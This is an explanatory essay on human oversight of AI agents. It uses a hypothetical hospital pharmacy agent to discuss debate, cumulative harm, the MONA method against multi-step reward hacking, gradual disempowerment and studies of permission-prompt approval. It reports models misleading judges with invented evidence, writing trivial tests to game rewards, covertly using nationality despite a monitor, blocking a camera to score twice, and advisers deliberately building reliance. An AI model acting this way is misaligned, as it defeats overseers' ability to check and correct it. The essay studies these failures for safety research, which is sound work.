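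Nobody had asked the model to mislead anyone, but it had learned to do so, for instance by supporting wrong answers with selected or invented evidence. The models are now old and the judges were short of time, so we can't infer much from the figures about a specialist reviewing a dosing table today. But they do show that an overseer who hasn't changed can become less reliable because the agent has been trained on ratings like hers.

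One remedy is to give the judge an AI critic. Shah and colleagues call this kind of help amplified oversight, and aim for a judgement as good as the person would reach if she understood all of the system's reasons and had unlimited time to reflect. In their example, a lawyer would need ages to check a contract thousands of pages long, but if a second AI system points to a flaw in a few lines, the lawyer can quickly decide whether it is real. They review experiments from 2022 and 2024 in which AI critiques helped people find problems in written summaries and catch more bugs in code. These results are encouraging for the dosing table, where a critic only has to point to one number and explain why it is too high.

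The critic may be wrong too, so researchers have proposed letting two AI systems debate. Each tries to expose flaws in what the other says, and a person decides who wins. The person only has to examine the one line of argument that the debaters end up disputing, rather than every possible argument. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute.

Debate can fail even if both debaters are very capable. An argument may have a thousand steps, one of them false, without either debater knowing which. The honest debater can then be sure that the conclusion is wrong and still have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of pointing to the faulty step. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. A proposed rule called cross-examination handles debaters who contradict themselves between lines of argument. Obfuscated arguments were still an open problem in 2025, according to Shah and colleagues.

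The experiments they review gave mixed results. Most used a reading test in which the debaters had the whole text and the judge saw only short quotations from it. Two 2022 studies with human debaters, by Parrish and colleagues, found no significant gain in the judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate helped when the debaters were strong humans, but not when GPT-4 replaced them. Arnesen and colleagues (2024) trained models to debate and improved the judge's accuracy by about 4%. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate was not significantly better than asking a weaker AI judge the question directly.

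Debate therefore seems to help most with missing facts, as with the supplier's email. There is less evidence that it makes up for missing expertise. Rein (2024) had models debate code before judges who couldn't program, and most of the findings were negative. All these experiments predate current models, which can probably argue much better both for and against the truth. The experiments also can't fully imitate the most important situation, in which the debaters understand far more than any human judge.

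How the help is presented also matters. Shah and colleagues warn that a judge who gets an answer with a persuasive explanation may always defer to it, in which case the person adds nothing. Tired judges may also fall back on rules of thumb, such as preferring the longer answer.

In some experiments, AI systems have been more persuasive than people. This is only indirect evidence about overseers, because participants in persuasion experiments are usually not responsible for checking a technical claim, and an engineer can open the backup file whatever the agent tells her. The danger is greatest for overseers who discuss a proposal with the agent and cannot independently check what it says.

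The hospital network could reduce the risk by showing the pharmacist only the proposed order and the stock figures, without any message from the agent. But then she would not hear about the supplier's email. It might be better to let the agent pass on information that she or a separate system can verify, such as the email, but not argue for approval. That would reveal the doubled concentration. It would not help with a dose whose danger only the agent understands, because the pharmacist would also need the agent's reasoning.

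## Can acceptable steps add up to a catastrophe?

The chief pharmacist could know everything the agent knows, apply her rule correctly to every order, and still lose the hospital network's reserves. Suppose she refuses any weekly order that would cut the 60-day reserve of critical drugs by 3% or more. She allows smaller cuts because stock expires and demand varies. The agent, instructed to save money, cuts the remaining reserve by 2% each week. After n weeks, 0.98ⁿ of the original reserve is left.

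| Week | Share of reserve left | Days of supply left | Days of supply removed that week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 58.8 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 82% | 49.0 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 67% | 40.1 | 0.8 |
| 35 | 49% | 29.6 | 0.6 |
| 52 | 35% | 21.0 | 0.4 |

After 35 weeks, less than half the reserve remains, and a month without deliveries would now exhaust it. The pharmacist has approved 35 orders, all well within her rule. Each order cuts 2% of what is left, so the cuts get smaller, and the one that takes the reserve below a month's supply looks more modest than the first.

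A stricter rule only slows this down. If she refused cuts of 1% or more, an agent that cut the reserve by 0.9% a week would halve it in 77 weeks. She can't set the limit at zero, because then the agent could never let the reserve fall. Her rule would work well enough if the reserve rose in some weeks and fell in others, because the changes would roughly cancel out, but it fails when they all go in the same direction.

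### Accumulation and interaction

Each of these orders does a little of the damage, which is accumulation. In other cases the steps do harm only in combination, which is interaction. Suppose the network stocks two antibiotics that can replace each other. In March the agent stops ordering one of them because the hospitals have plenty of the other. In June it stops ordering the other, citing an old note that the first can replace it. Either decision alone would have been fine, but together they leave the hospitals with neither drug.

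A limit on the total change would protect the reserves but might miss the antibiotics problem, because there the agent made only two ordinary changes to its orders. Checking the situation an action would leave behind works better. If the pharmacist asks how many days of supply will remain and which antibiotics the hospitals will have in July, she can catch both problems without reading any old orders. But somebody has to know which questions to ask, and much of what an agent does has no measure like days of supply.

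Accumulated steps can also lead to a catastrophe by combining with an event outside the agent's control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a series of less severe disruptions that weaken a system until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. The cuts to the reserve harm no patient until a supplier fails, so the hospitals' safety record could look perfect for all 35 weeks.

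### Removing the reason to prepare

An agent can combine steps harmfully by accident, but training can also teach it to do so. *MONA*, a 2025 paper by Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, calls this multi-step reward hacking. The agent earns a high total reward through a strategy its designers don't want, and at least two of the steps are each necessary for that reward but not sufficient alone. In single-step reward hacking, one unwanted action earns a high reward by itself.

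Farquhar and colleagues expect multi-step reward hacking to be much harder to detect. There are far more possible sequences than single actions, and early steps can make later ones hard to evaluate reliably. Developers usually correct the reward after they notice hacking, which doesn't help if they never notice it. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) is a training method meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking even when nobody detects it.

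Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action

a = argmaxₐ ( r(sᵢ, a) + E[γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …] )

Here sᵢ is the situation at step i and r(sᵢ, a) is the immediate reward for action a. The expected value E covers all the later rewards, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much they count. MONA replaces the later rewards with the overseer's forecast:

a = argmaxₐ ( rᴵ(sᵢ, a) + rᴬ(sᵢ, a) )

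The term rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is the overseer's approval, her estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only because the overseer thinks each step is useful for later. This implements much of what Christiano proposed for approval-directed agents.

Suppose the hospital agent writes a checklist for grading stock reports, then writes a report that somebody grades with that checklist. The figures are invented, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones.

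| Checklist | Reward and approval now | Reward for the report | Total under ordinary training | Total under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 1.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Too easy | 0.9 | 10.0 | 10.9 | 0.9 |

Ordinary training reinforces the easy checklist because of the points it brings later. Under MONA, those points affect only how the agent learns to write reports, so training favours the thorough checklist, which the overseer rated higher. She doesn't have to realise that the easy checklist is a trick. But if she had rated both at 1.0, MONA would give the agent no reason to prefer either.

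Theorem 3.1 in the paper states this in terms of control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could earn more reward by controlling it directly. When it acts, an ordinary agent has this incentive over the current situation and reward and all later ones, while a MONA agent has it only over the current situation, the immediate reward and the approval. The proof traces cause and effect from the action through each later situation to the later rewards. Those rewards count under ordinary training but not under MONA, so a MONA agent has no control incentive over later situations.

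The theorem doesn't remove the agent's incentive to influence the approval it gets now, for example by making a bad action sound useful. A MONA agent could therefore learn to mislead the pharmacist about today's order, but it would gain nothing from using that order to make her more likely to approve next month's.

The overseer's forecasts limit how well the agent can perform. Farquhar and colleagues prove that with perfect forecasts of each action's value, MONA finds the best possible strategy. If the overseer instead forecasts each action's value as if a human expert will finish the task, the agent does at least as well as that expert. It can do better, because choosing the best next step is easier than carrying out the whole task.

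### Three experiments

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training on three tasks, using the same rewards for both, so any difference came from how far ahead each method counted rewards.

In one task, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model graded the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The researchers trained on 649 problems and ran each method ten times, with different random choices each time.

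Models with ordinary training learned to write correct but trivial tests. After about 500 training steps, one of them wrote the same test ten times for a sorting problem, using an already sorted list, so a program that returned its input unchanged passed every test. These models earned high rewards but did badly on better tests the researchers had withheld. The MONA models earned less reward but wrote better programs. Both kinds of model tried writing trivial tests during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

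Another task, also with Gemini 1.5 Flash, used made-up loan applications. The model had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it based only on the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality in the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time.

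Across five seeds, models with ordinary training scored higher than is possible without using nationality, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, these models' scores fell sharply, which confirmed that nationality was affecting their decisions. The MONA models scored about as well as possible without nationality, and changing it made little difference to their scores.

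The experiment is better evidence that a monitor can miss a harmful combination of steps than that monitoring causes one. The monitor may not have taught the model to hide what it was doing. When the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that the model gained from mentioning nationality, the results were much the same. They suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training began.

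The third task, Camera Dropbox, was a simple game on a four-by-four grid. A program was supposed to push one box into a hole, after which a camera would see the box and end the game. If the program blocked the camera's view, it could push in a second box and score twice. The researchers varied how many steps ahead the program optimised. With accurate approval, a program that looked one step ahead pushed in a single box, while those that looked further ahead learned to block the camera.

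The researchers then added random errors to the approval. One-step programs failed at the task more often, and good results required a somewhat longer horizon, but the program still did well without cheating over a range of horizons. In separate tests with a neural network, the methods differed in the same way over ten runs of each. MONA also corrected a network that had started out cheating every time.

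A fourth experiment was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in repeated auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this but never settled on it, so there was no lasting collusion for MONA to prevent.

The results support the theory, but they come from small settings designed to contain a hack. Both language model tasks had only two steps, whereas the hospital agent takes thousands of actions a day. The model was also far weaker than current ones, which could probably find subtler combinations of steps. Under MONA, a stronger model should have no more reason than a weaker one to prepare a later hack, but its individual actions would be harder to judge.

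### Approval has to come before the result

MONA stopped working when the approval depended on results. In a variant of the loan task, a fixed copy of the model made a decision from each rewritten application, and that decision's score served as the approval. Although the agent still optimised only one step, nationality began to affect the decisions again, because rewritten applications that conveyed it led to better scores.

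The overseer therefore has to judge in advance whether a step seems sensible. If the chief pharmacist rated orders by next quarter's savings, she would reward the orders that run down the reserve. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of options. In the safest and most restrictive, the overseer approves a step only if it would help her finish the task herself. She could instead predict how useful the step will be if the agent continues, or ask better forecasters, but they might correctly predict a high score without mentioning that it comes from a hack. At the other end of the range, she waits for the real outcome, which turns MONA back into ordinary training.

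*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined MONA with approval supplied by a learned model. In the original data, which Heath checked without repeating the full training, the agent cheated in 91.5% of games under ordinary training and in none under MONA with perfect approval. Heath then trained simple classifiers to recognise intended behaviour and cheating, and used the difference between their predictions as approval. The best version never cheated, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of games, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval.

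This is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe. Heath trained these programs for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly ran each version once. As Heath points out, a program that fails at almost everything has few opportunities to cheat. The result does show that the outcome in the original game depended heavily on perfect approval.

MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks, so developers have to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge. It may make agents less capable, too. In 2016 AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant, and an overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues thought the systems of early 2025 were too weak to justify a loss of capability, so they did not recommend MONA for them. An agent may also have aims that its training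 never rewarded, and could pursue them over many steps. And a step with an immediate benefit can set up a later hack by accident, though Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than a deliberate search for one.

MONA is also less useful against the shrinking reserve, because each cut saves money in the week the agent makes it, so the agent doesn't need to look ahead to benefit. In the paper's terms, the cuts are a series of single-step hacks, which MONA would reinforce as long as the pharmacist approved each order. MONA would help only if her forecast accounted for the trend. It is therefore better suited to interaction, where the early steps are rewarded only later, than to accumulation, where every step is rewarded immediately.

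### When the overseer changes too

So far the pharmacist's judgement has stayed the same while the steps added up. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models a case in which the person's independence is what runs down. An AI system can only give advice, and the person is free to ignore it. The share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice is ε, which changes after each message:

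εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)εₜ + η(1 − εₜ)

Here η is how much a message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. Suppose reliance starts at zero and never fades, and every message has an η of 0.02. The share of decisions the person makes independently shrinks by 2% with each message, just as the reserve did. After 35 messages, the advice determines slightly more than half of the person's decisions.

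A check on each message could easily miss this, because in the model a message can deepen reliance even if it recommends what the person would have done anyway.

Oberman also works out when an adviser that earns reward for approval in each round would build up reliance on purpose. Doing so gives up some reward early for more later, so it is worthwhile only if enough rounds remain. In one worked example, the best strategy includes it in sessions of 16 rounds but never in sessions of 15. An adviser could therefore behave well throughout a series of short tests, then build up reliance under the same rewards in a product that remembers its users for months.

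Limiting the adviser's influence on each exchange does not necessarily keep its total influence small. If each step differs from what the person would have done by at most κ, the total loss is at most κ/(1 − γ)² by a general bound, where γ again sets how much the future counts. For κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 100, which is also the most value the person could ever have had. So with a 1% limit per step, the bound does not rule out losing all of that value, although the actual loss may be much smaller.

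An enforced cap on ε itself limits how much control the person can lose. Erasing the adviser's memory often enough removes its incentive to make the person rely on it. Neither measure restores control the person has already lost. These results are mathematical, not empirical, and the model leaves out the most sensible way to use advice, which is to learn from it and then make one's own plan. Someone who does that may become more capable with each message.

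### When nobody planned the outcome

The hospital network has one agent and one overseer who could, in principle, look back over everything the agent did. In a society, the steps come from many organisations, and the outcome may be one that nobody planned. Christiano's warning that even a low-stakes world could deteriorate applies here. Safeguards might spread every big change over thousands of days without making the small steps easier to understand.

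Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that people could lose their influence over society in this way, and call the process gradual disempowerment. People influence governments and companies through deliberate choices, such as how they vote and what they buy, and also because these institutions need their work. If AI systems take over more of the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken. For instance, a government that no longer depends on its citizens' labour has less reason to represent them.

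Each step could be reasonable by itself. A company replaces its clerks with a cheaper AI system, and its competitors follow to stay in business. A ministry lets an AI system draft its regulations because the drafts are better. The changes may reinforce each other, since people with less economic power find it harder to defend their political power. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this. They think the loss of power could be permanent and might end in human extinction.

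*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay by the researcher Tom Davidson, disputes much of this. Davidson argues that even if nobody earns wages, some people will still own capital, and AI systems can invest it for them. People would also still choose which films and ideas to spend their time on, even if AI systems produced most of them. And he doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would let themselves lose control if truthful AI advisers were warning them about it. He finds it more plausible that a small group of people would end up with nearly all the power, or that the AI systems would turn out to be misaligned after all. He guesses that each of these outcomes is about ten times as likely as one where everyone loses power even though the alignment problem has been solved.

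His most relevant objection is that people can respond as the problem emerges. A sudden takeover might leave no time to react, but a gradual one gives people years to study it, with powerful AI systems to help them and a strong incentive to act. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) makes a related criticism from sociology. Jedlička considers it implausible that each change would strengthen the next until society reached catastrophe without meaningful opposition, because people interpret what is happening to them, organise against it and sometimes reverse it. Their reaction might not be orderly, and Jedlička expects that the anticipation of advanced AI could itself cause serious conflict.

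The history of the British monarchy gives each side some support. Britain's tax authority is still named for the king, who has no say over taxes, so formal authority can outlast real power. But kings noticed they were losing that power and fought to keep it, so removing it took a civil war, an execution and a revolution.

These objections are strong when the people who see a trend can still stop it. The pharmacist who discovers the shrinking reserve in week 35 can order more stock if the suppliers are still delivering, because the cuts have not reduced her authority to do so. In gradual disempowerment and in Oberman's model, the ability to object itself declines, so a late discovery helps less than an early one. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that AI systems with great influence over culture would make it harder for people to coordinate. Davidson himself describes a version in which people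 come to prefer AI systems that play down the long-term risk, because the warnings are unwelcome and the benefits are immediate. He finds this more convincing than he had expected.

### Reviewing the whole sequence

For a single agent, the obvious remedy is to review steps together as well as one at a time. The simplest way to do this is to set a cumulative limit. If the pharmacist refuses any order that would take the reserve more than 10% below its original 60 days, she stops the agent at the sixth cut, with 54 days left.

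The starting point has to stay fixed. If she measured the 10% from the level at the start of each quarter, the agent could make five cuts every quarter, and after three years only 30% of the reserve would remain. A minimum of, say, 45 days would prevent this. But somebody has to decide in advance which quantities need a minimum, and might not think to set one for the number of interchangeable antibiotics.

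Looking for trends requires less foresight. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that armed forces might not notice subtle losses of human control until they have ceded authority. It suggests methods such as time-series forecasting, which looks for patterns in repeated measurements.

Suppose ordinary changes in demand and deliveries also move the reserve up or down, independently each week, with a standard deviation of 3%. A single 2% cut can't be distinguished from this ordinary variation. Over nine weeks, the random error in the average weekly change shrinks to 1%, so an average fall of 2% is twice that error, large enough to notice while 50 days of supply remain. However, if the network tracks 2,000 products this way, about 45 of them would be false alarms. If the pharmacist waits until a fall is three times the error, there would be only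 about three false alarms, but detection would take 21 weeks, when 39 days of supply remain.

She can also ask the agent for its plan. If it proposed to cut the reserve by half over the next eight months, she would refuse without having to find the pattern herself. This works only if the agent has such a plan, describes it honestly and keeps to it. An agent that makes the cheapest acceptable order each week has no plan to show her, although it could still forecast where those orders would lead. A plan lets the pharmacist see how the orders add up, but it is harder to judge than a single order because she has to understand more at once.

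A reviewer who reads the whole history doesn't have to rely on a plan, but the number of combinations of actions grows quickly. The hospital agent's 4,000 actions a day form about 8 million pairs and more than 10 billion groups of three. Nobody can check them all, so the reviewer needs to compare each new action with a record of the current state, such as which drugs are in stock and which backups are intact.

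Some systems, such as the gate that Kang and colleagues tested, already judge actions together. But that gate checks only whether each step could be undone, so it would not flag 35 stock orders, each of which the network could reverse. To measure how much reviewing whole sequences helps, researchers could have reviewers judge the same sequences both step by step and as a whole, then compare how many harmful sequences they let through and how many harmless ones they block.

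## Do people stop dangerous actions when asked to approve them?

Prior approval protects the patient records only if the person who sees the command to delete them refuses it. Anthropic has tested how often people refuse dangerous commands from its coding agent, Claude Code. Until August 2026, Claude Code's default was to ask for the user's approval with a permission prompt before it ran a command or changed a file.

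Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no damage. Testers refused the command 143 times (13.6%). An AI model that checks each command before it runs blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

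About six in seven of the testers approved, whereas nearly all would have refused if the commonsense reply were right about people. With a sample this large, chance would shift the approval rate by only about two percentage points in either direction.

Testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. The drop may reflect approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention after approving many actions in a row. But Anthropic does not say whether it chose the moment of the dangerous prompt at random, so the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may partly have been those who clicked fastest from the start. Fatigue can't be the main reason for the low overall rate, because testers missed about 83% of the commands even early in a session.

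### What a person adds to an automated reviewer

Anthropic also reports that the automated reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers approved and testers blocked six that the automated reviewer allowed. The other figures in this table follow by subtraction.

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
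| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught 15% of the commands that the automated reviewer caught, but only 5% of those it missed (6 of 116). If the two had made their mistakes independently, people would have caught about 16 of the 116. Some commands were probably harder for both to recognise. Adding human review to the automated reviewer would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 (89.0%) to 943 (89.6%). A person who reviews prompts as these testers did is therefore a poor backup for an automated reviewer, but some kind of backup is needed, because 110 commands got past both.

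The study has important limits. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where destroying a file would not have mattered to them. An engineer looking after a live hospital database has much more reason to read each command, and would probably catch more. But the testers also knew that they were being evaluated, though not on what, and this may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic was also using the article to justify replacing most permission prompts with the automated reviewer by default. The article does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so we can't tell whether the few who refused had recognised the danger or just tended to refuse commands.

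The testers probably also lacked a plain description of what they were approving, though the definition of an obviously harmful action assumes one. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Someone who approves such a command might well refuse it if they read in plain English what it would destroy.

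### How people answer prompts in their own work

The testers' habits resemble those of ordinary users. Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. Its earlier figure, in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), was 93%.

Careful users could still approve nearly every command, because most commands are harmless. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of commands. Rejection rates for different kinds of request are more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval and 3% of its individual commands, so the same people seem willing to say no when asked a different kind of question.

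A plan usually arrives before the work begins, is written in ordinary language, and concerns something the user has an opinion about, whereas permission prompts interrupt the work dozens or hundreds of times a day. People also reject plans because they would prefer another approach, so the 39% does not measure how well they spot danger. Still, the contrast suggests that an agent should ask rarely and describe the result of an action instead of its technical form. If the hospital agent proposed to "remove duplicate patient records in all twelve hospitals", an engineer would probably ask how it had identified the duplicates, but she might not ask if the same action appeared as line 40 of a maintenance script.

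Many users avoid approval prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without approval, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that gaps in user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do to the files. Some cases involved both.

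In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners similarly said they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were in a hurry. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect habit or deadlines more than trust in the agent.

Anthropic studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session for how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 out of 10 meant harm comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm scored 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of flagged sessions with the automated reviewer.

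Users chose which kind of review to work under, so the two groups may have differed in experience or in the riskiness of their tasks. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions. Suppose people ran 100,000 sessions under each kind of review, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 of the manual ones but 3,000 of the automated ones. At the reported rates, there would be 63 harmful sessions with manual approval and 72 with the automated reviewer, so the automated reviewer would have the worse record. The real numbers may be very different, but without them the comparison is only supporting evidence for the controlled study.

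### When the work looks fine

In the tester study, the danger was visible in the command. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the danger isn't visible. They first interviewed 12 regular AI users. Several said they noticed only after something had gone wrong that they hadn't been checking. One recalled paying more attention again after an AI system cited an article that didn't exist.

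They then had 36 people each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another third, it contained an error that made the supplied checks fail and a comment explaining the problem. In the rest, it had a silent defect, meaning that the code passed the checks but broke one of the requirements. For example, one program for calculating a customer's bill ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The instructions included a warning that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

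Participants readily noticed the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 79% of cases where they handed in defective code, they rated their confidence that it met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Most of them had made some effort. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage | Silent-defect tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the required one | 65 |
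| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways, one of them by reading and editing the code directly. The largest loss came at the second stage, where people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work without saying what to look for. In a session log, this would look like active review. The hospital's engineer could similarly open the status page, see that last night's backup had succeeded, and feel that she had checked it.

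For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025 and found that they also rely on such shortcuts. Most had never made a habit of watching an agent's reasoning as it worked. When they reviewed the result, they tended to treat passing tests as proof of correct code and the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done. Several said they had to trust the agent when it used a programming library they didn't know.

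Some of this was reasonable, because the developers had usually split the work into small pieces that were easy to test, and several put their effort into planning and setting limits before the agent began. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete, and another read and approved every line of important code. Twelve of the 17 worked at the researchers' own company, Microsoft, and their tasks were fairly small, so the interviews are better evidence of the kinds of shortcut people take than of how common those shortcuts are. But they do qualify the encouraging figure on plans, because a developer who studies the plan and then assumes the agent followed it may not notice a dangerous command that was never in the plan.

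### Automation bias and the cost of a reliable agent

Psychologists studied these problems in people using other machines long before AI agents existed. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Complacency is the related tendency to monitor a system less closely because it has been reliable. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. When a machine takes over the routine work, its operator still has to handle the rare emergencies but loses the practice that would have prepared her for them.

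This research makes the testers' results less surprising. When a prompt has been harmless 50 times, people have good reason to expect it to be harmless again. Reading less closely may even be a sensible way to save time when the risk is an ordinary error, but it is a poor strategy for catastrophic actions, where a single mistaken approval can outweigh all the time saved.

AI agents can sway experts too. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describes an Anthropic experiment in which 50 analysts used Claude Code to evaluate a fictional advice programme for farms. For each of four decisions about method, the researchers had secretly told the agent to favour one of two reasonable options, chosen at random. Analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if it had no influence. When they had already stated a different preference,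 they switched in 60% of cases. Afterwards, 77% used the agent's arguments in at least one answer, but only 15% said where the arguments came from.

Both options were defensible, so an analyst who deferred to the AI lost little. The experiment covered a single task, as UA.News' *Analysts chose AI’s position in 86% of cases* notes, and the agents had instructions to argue for their side. The results suggest that an expert's approval may be less independent than she thinks when a harmful choice looks like one of two reasonable ones, as with the altered dosing table, though they don't show that the analysts would have accepted a disastrous recommendation.

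Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, go further and argue that overseeing agents makes people worse at it. An agent produces more plans, commands and explanations than its overseer can follow, so she relies on quick impressions. Because she does less of the work herself, she also loses the skills needed to judge it. If developers then use her hasty approvals as training data, they would be training on some of the mistaken ratings that Christiano worried about, and the agent may learn to produce whatever is easiest to approve, such as confident summaries that leave out complications.

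Some steps have better support than others. The tester study fits the claim about attention within a session, but it doesn't measure whether people lose skills over months or years. For the claim about skills, Mitchell and colleagues rely on research into other kinds of automation, developers' own accounts and early studies of people who write with AI. The feedback loop is a prediction. They also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that judging a page of search results is much easier than following a long series of actions while it is under way. That difference in difficulty is a fair point, but it doesn't show that people can't learn.

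### Better questions and better reviewers

An organisation with one-line prompts and tired reviewers could try to fix both problems by asking fewer questions, writing better prompts and training the reviewers. There is some evidence on each of these measures.

In one study, people were no stricter when they were asked to approve fewer and more suspicious actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these unrequested actions. For another group, an AI model let eight of the harmless actions through and referred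 the other ten to the person, including all seven unrequested ones. This group blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions.

Another group could set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan recruited some of this group later than the others, which makes the comparison less reliable. The actions were also mild, so the study is about unwanted help more than danger. Most participants approved a call to the airport to confirm their flight, for example, and some may have been glad of it. But the study does show that when a rule requires the agent to ask first, the outcome still depends on the person's answer.

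Better questions seem to help more. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 2026) tested four approval designs on 80 volunteers, 20 for each. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file, but the request doesn't show that the file contains the raw invoice data.

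The simplest prompt gave a short description of the action. A second added the action's exact details, and a third also showed the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps. The fullest prompt contained the same facts as the log, but connected them in a statement of what the action would do, such as sending the auditor a file built from raw invoice data. It did not indicate whether the action broke the rules. The table compares the results with those of Anthropic and Yan.

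| Study and type of prompt | Harmful or unrequested actions | Share of these blocked | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary prompts | 1 per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Yan, every action | 7 in 18 | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Yan, only referred actions | 7 in 10 | 53.9% | 3.1% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 6 in 12 | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues, exact details | 6 in 12 | 56.7% | 10.0% |
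| Hossain and colleagues, instructions and log | 6 in 12 | 67.5% | 12.5% |
| Hossain and colleagues, stated consequence | 6 in 12 | 75.8% | 14.2% |

The fullest design cut the miss rate from 55% to 24%. Most of the gain came from giving people the relevant facts. Connecting those facts lowered the rate by a further 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the range of uncertainty includes zero, so that gain could be due to chance. When the harm depended on several earlier steps, people missed 7 of 30 cases with either the connected version or the log. A clear sentence about the next action may still not be enough for people to catch this kind of harm.

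People also took longer to decide, with a median of 33 seconds compared with 16 for the plainest prompt. The hospital network could review a few dozen of its agent's actions a day this way, but not all 4,000.

The success rates in the table are probably higher than they would be for catastrophic actions. Half of the requests in this study were harmful, so the volunteers soon had reason to be suspicious. The lowest rate in the table comes from the study where danger was rarest, but the studies differ in too many other ways to establish the cause. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main risk when violations are rare. A reviewer in a hospital might work for years without seeing a catastrophic request.

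Skill and feedback also matter. In the study of silent defects, the share of defects participants fixed rose from 28% to 51% after they saw their results from the first three tasks. They did not check more often afterward, but their checks were better targeted and they understood the results better. Some of the improvement may have come from practice. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but one group had only seven people and the other six. Experience with AI agents made no difference. It would therefore make sense to choose reviewers who know databases or drugs well, even if they have rarely used an agent.

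The effect of a warning may not last. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the older findings on complacency.

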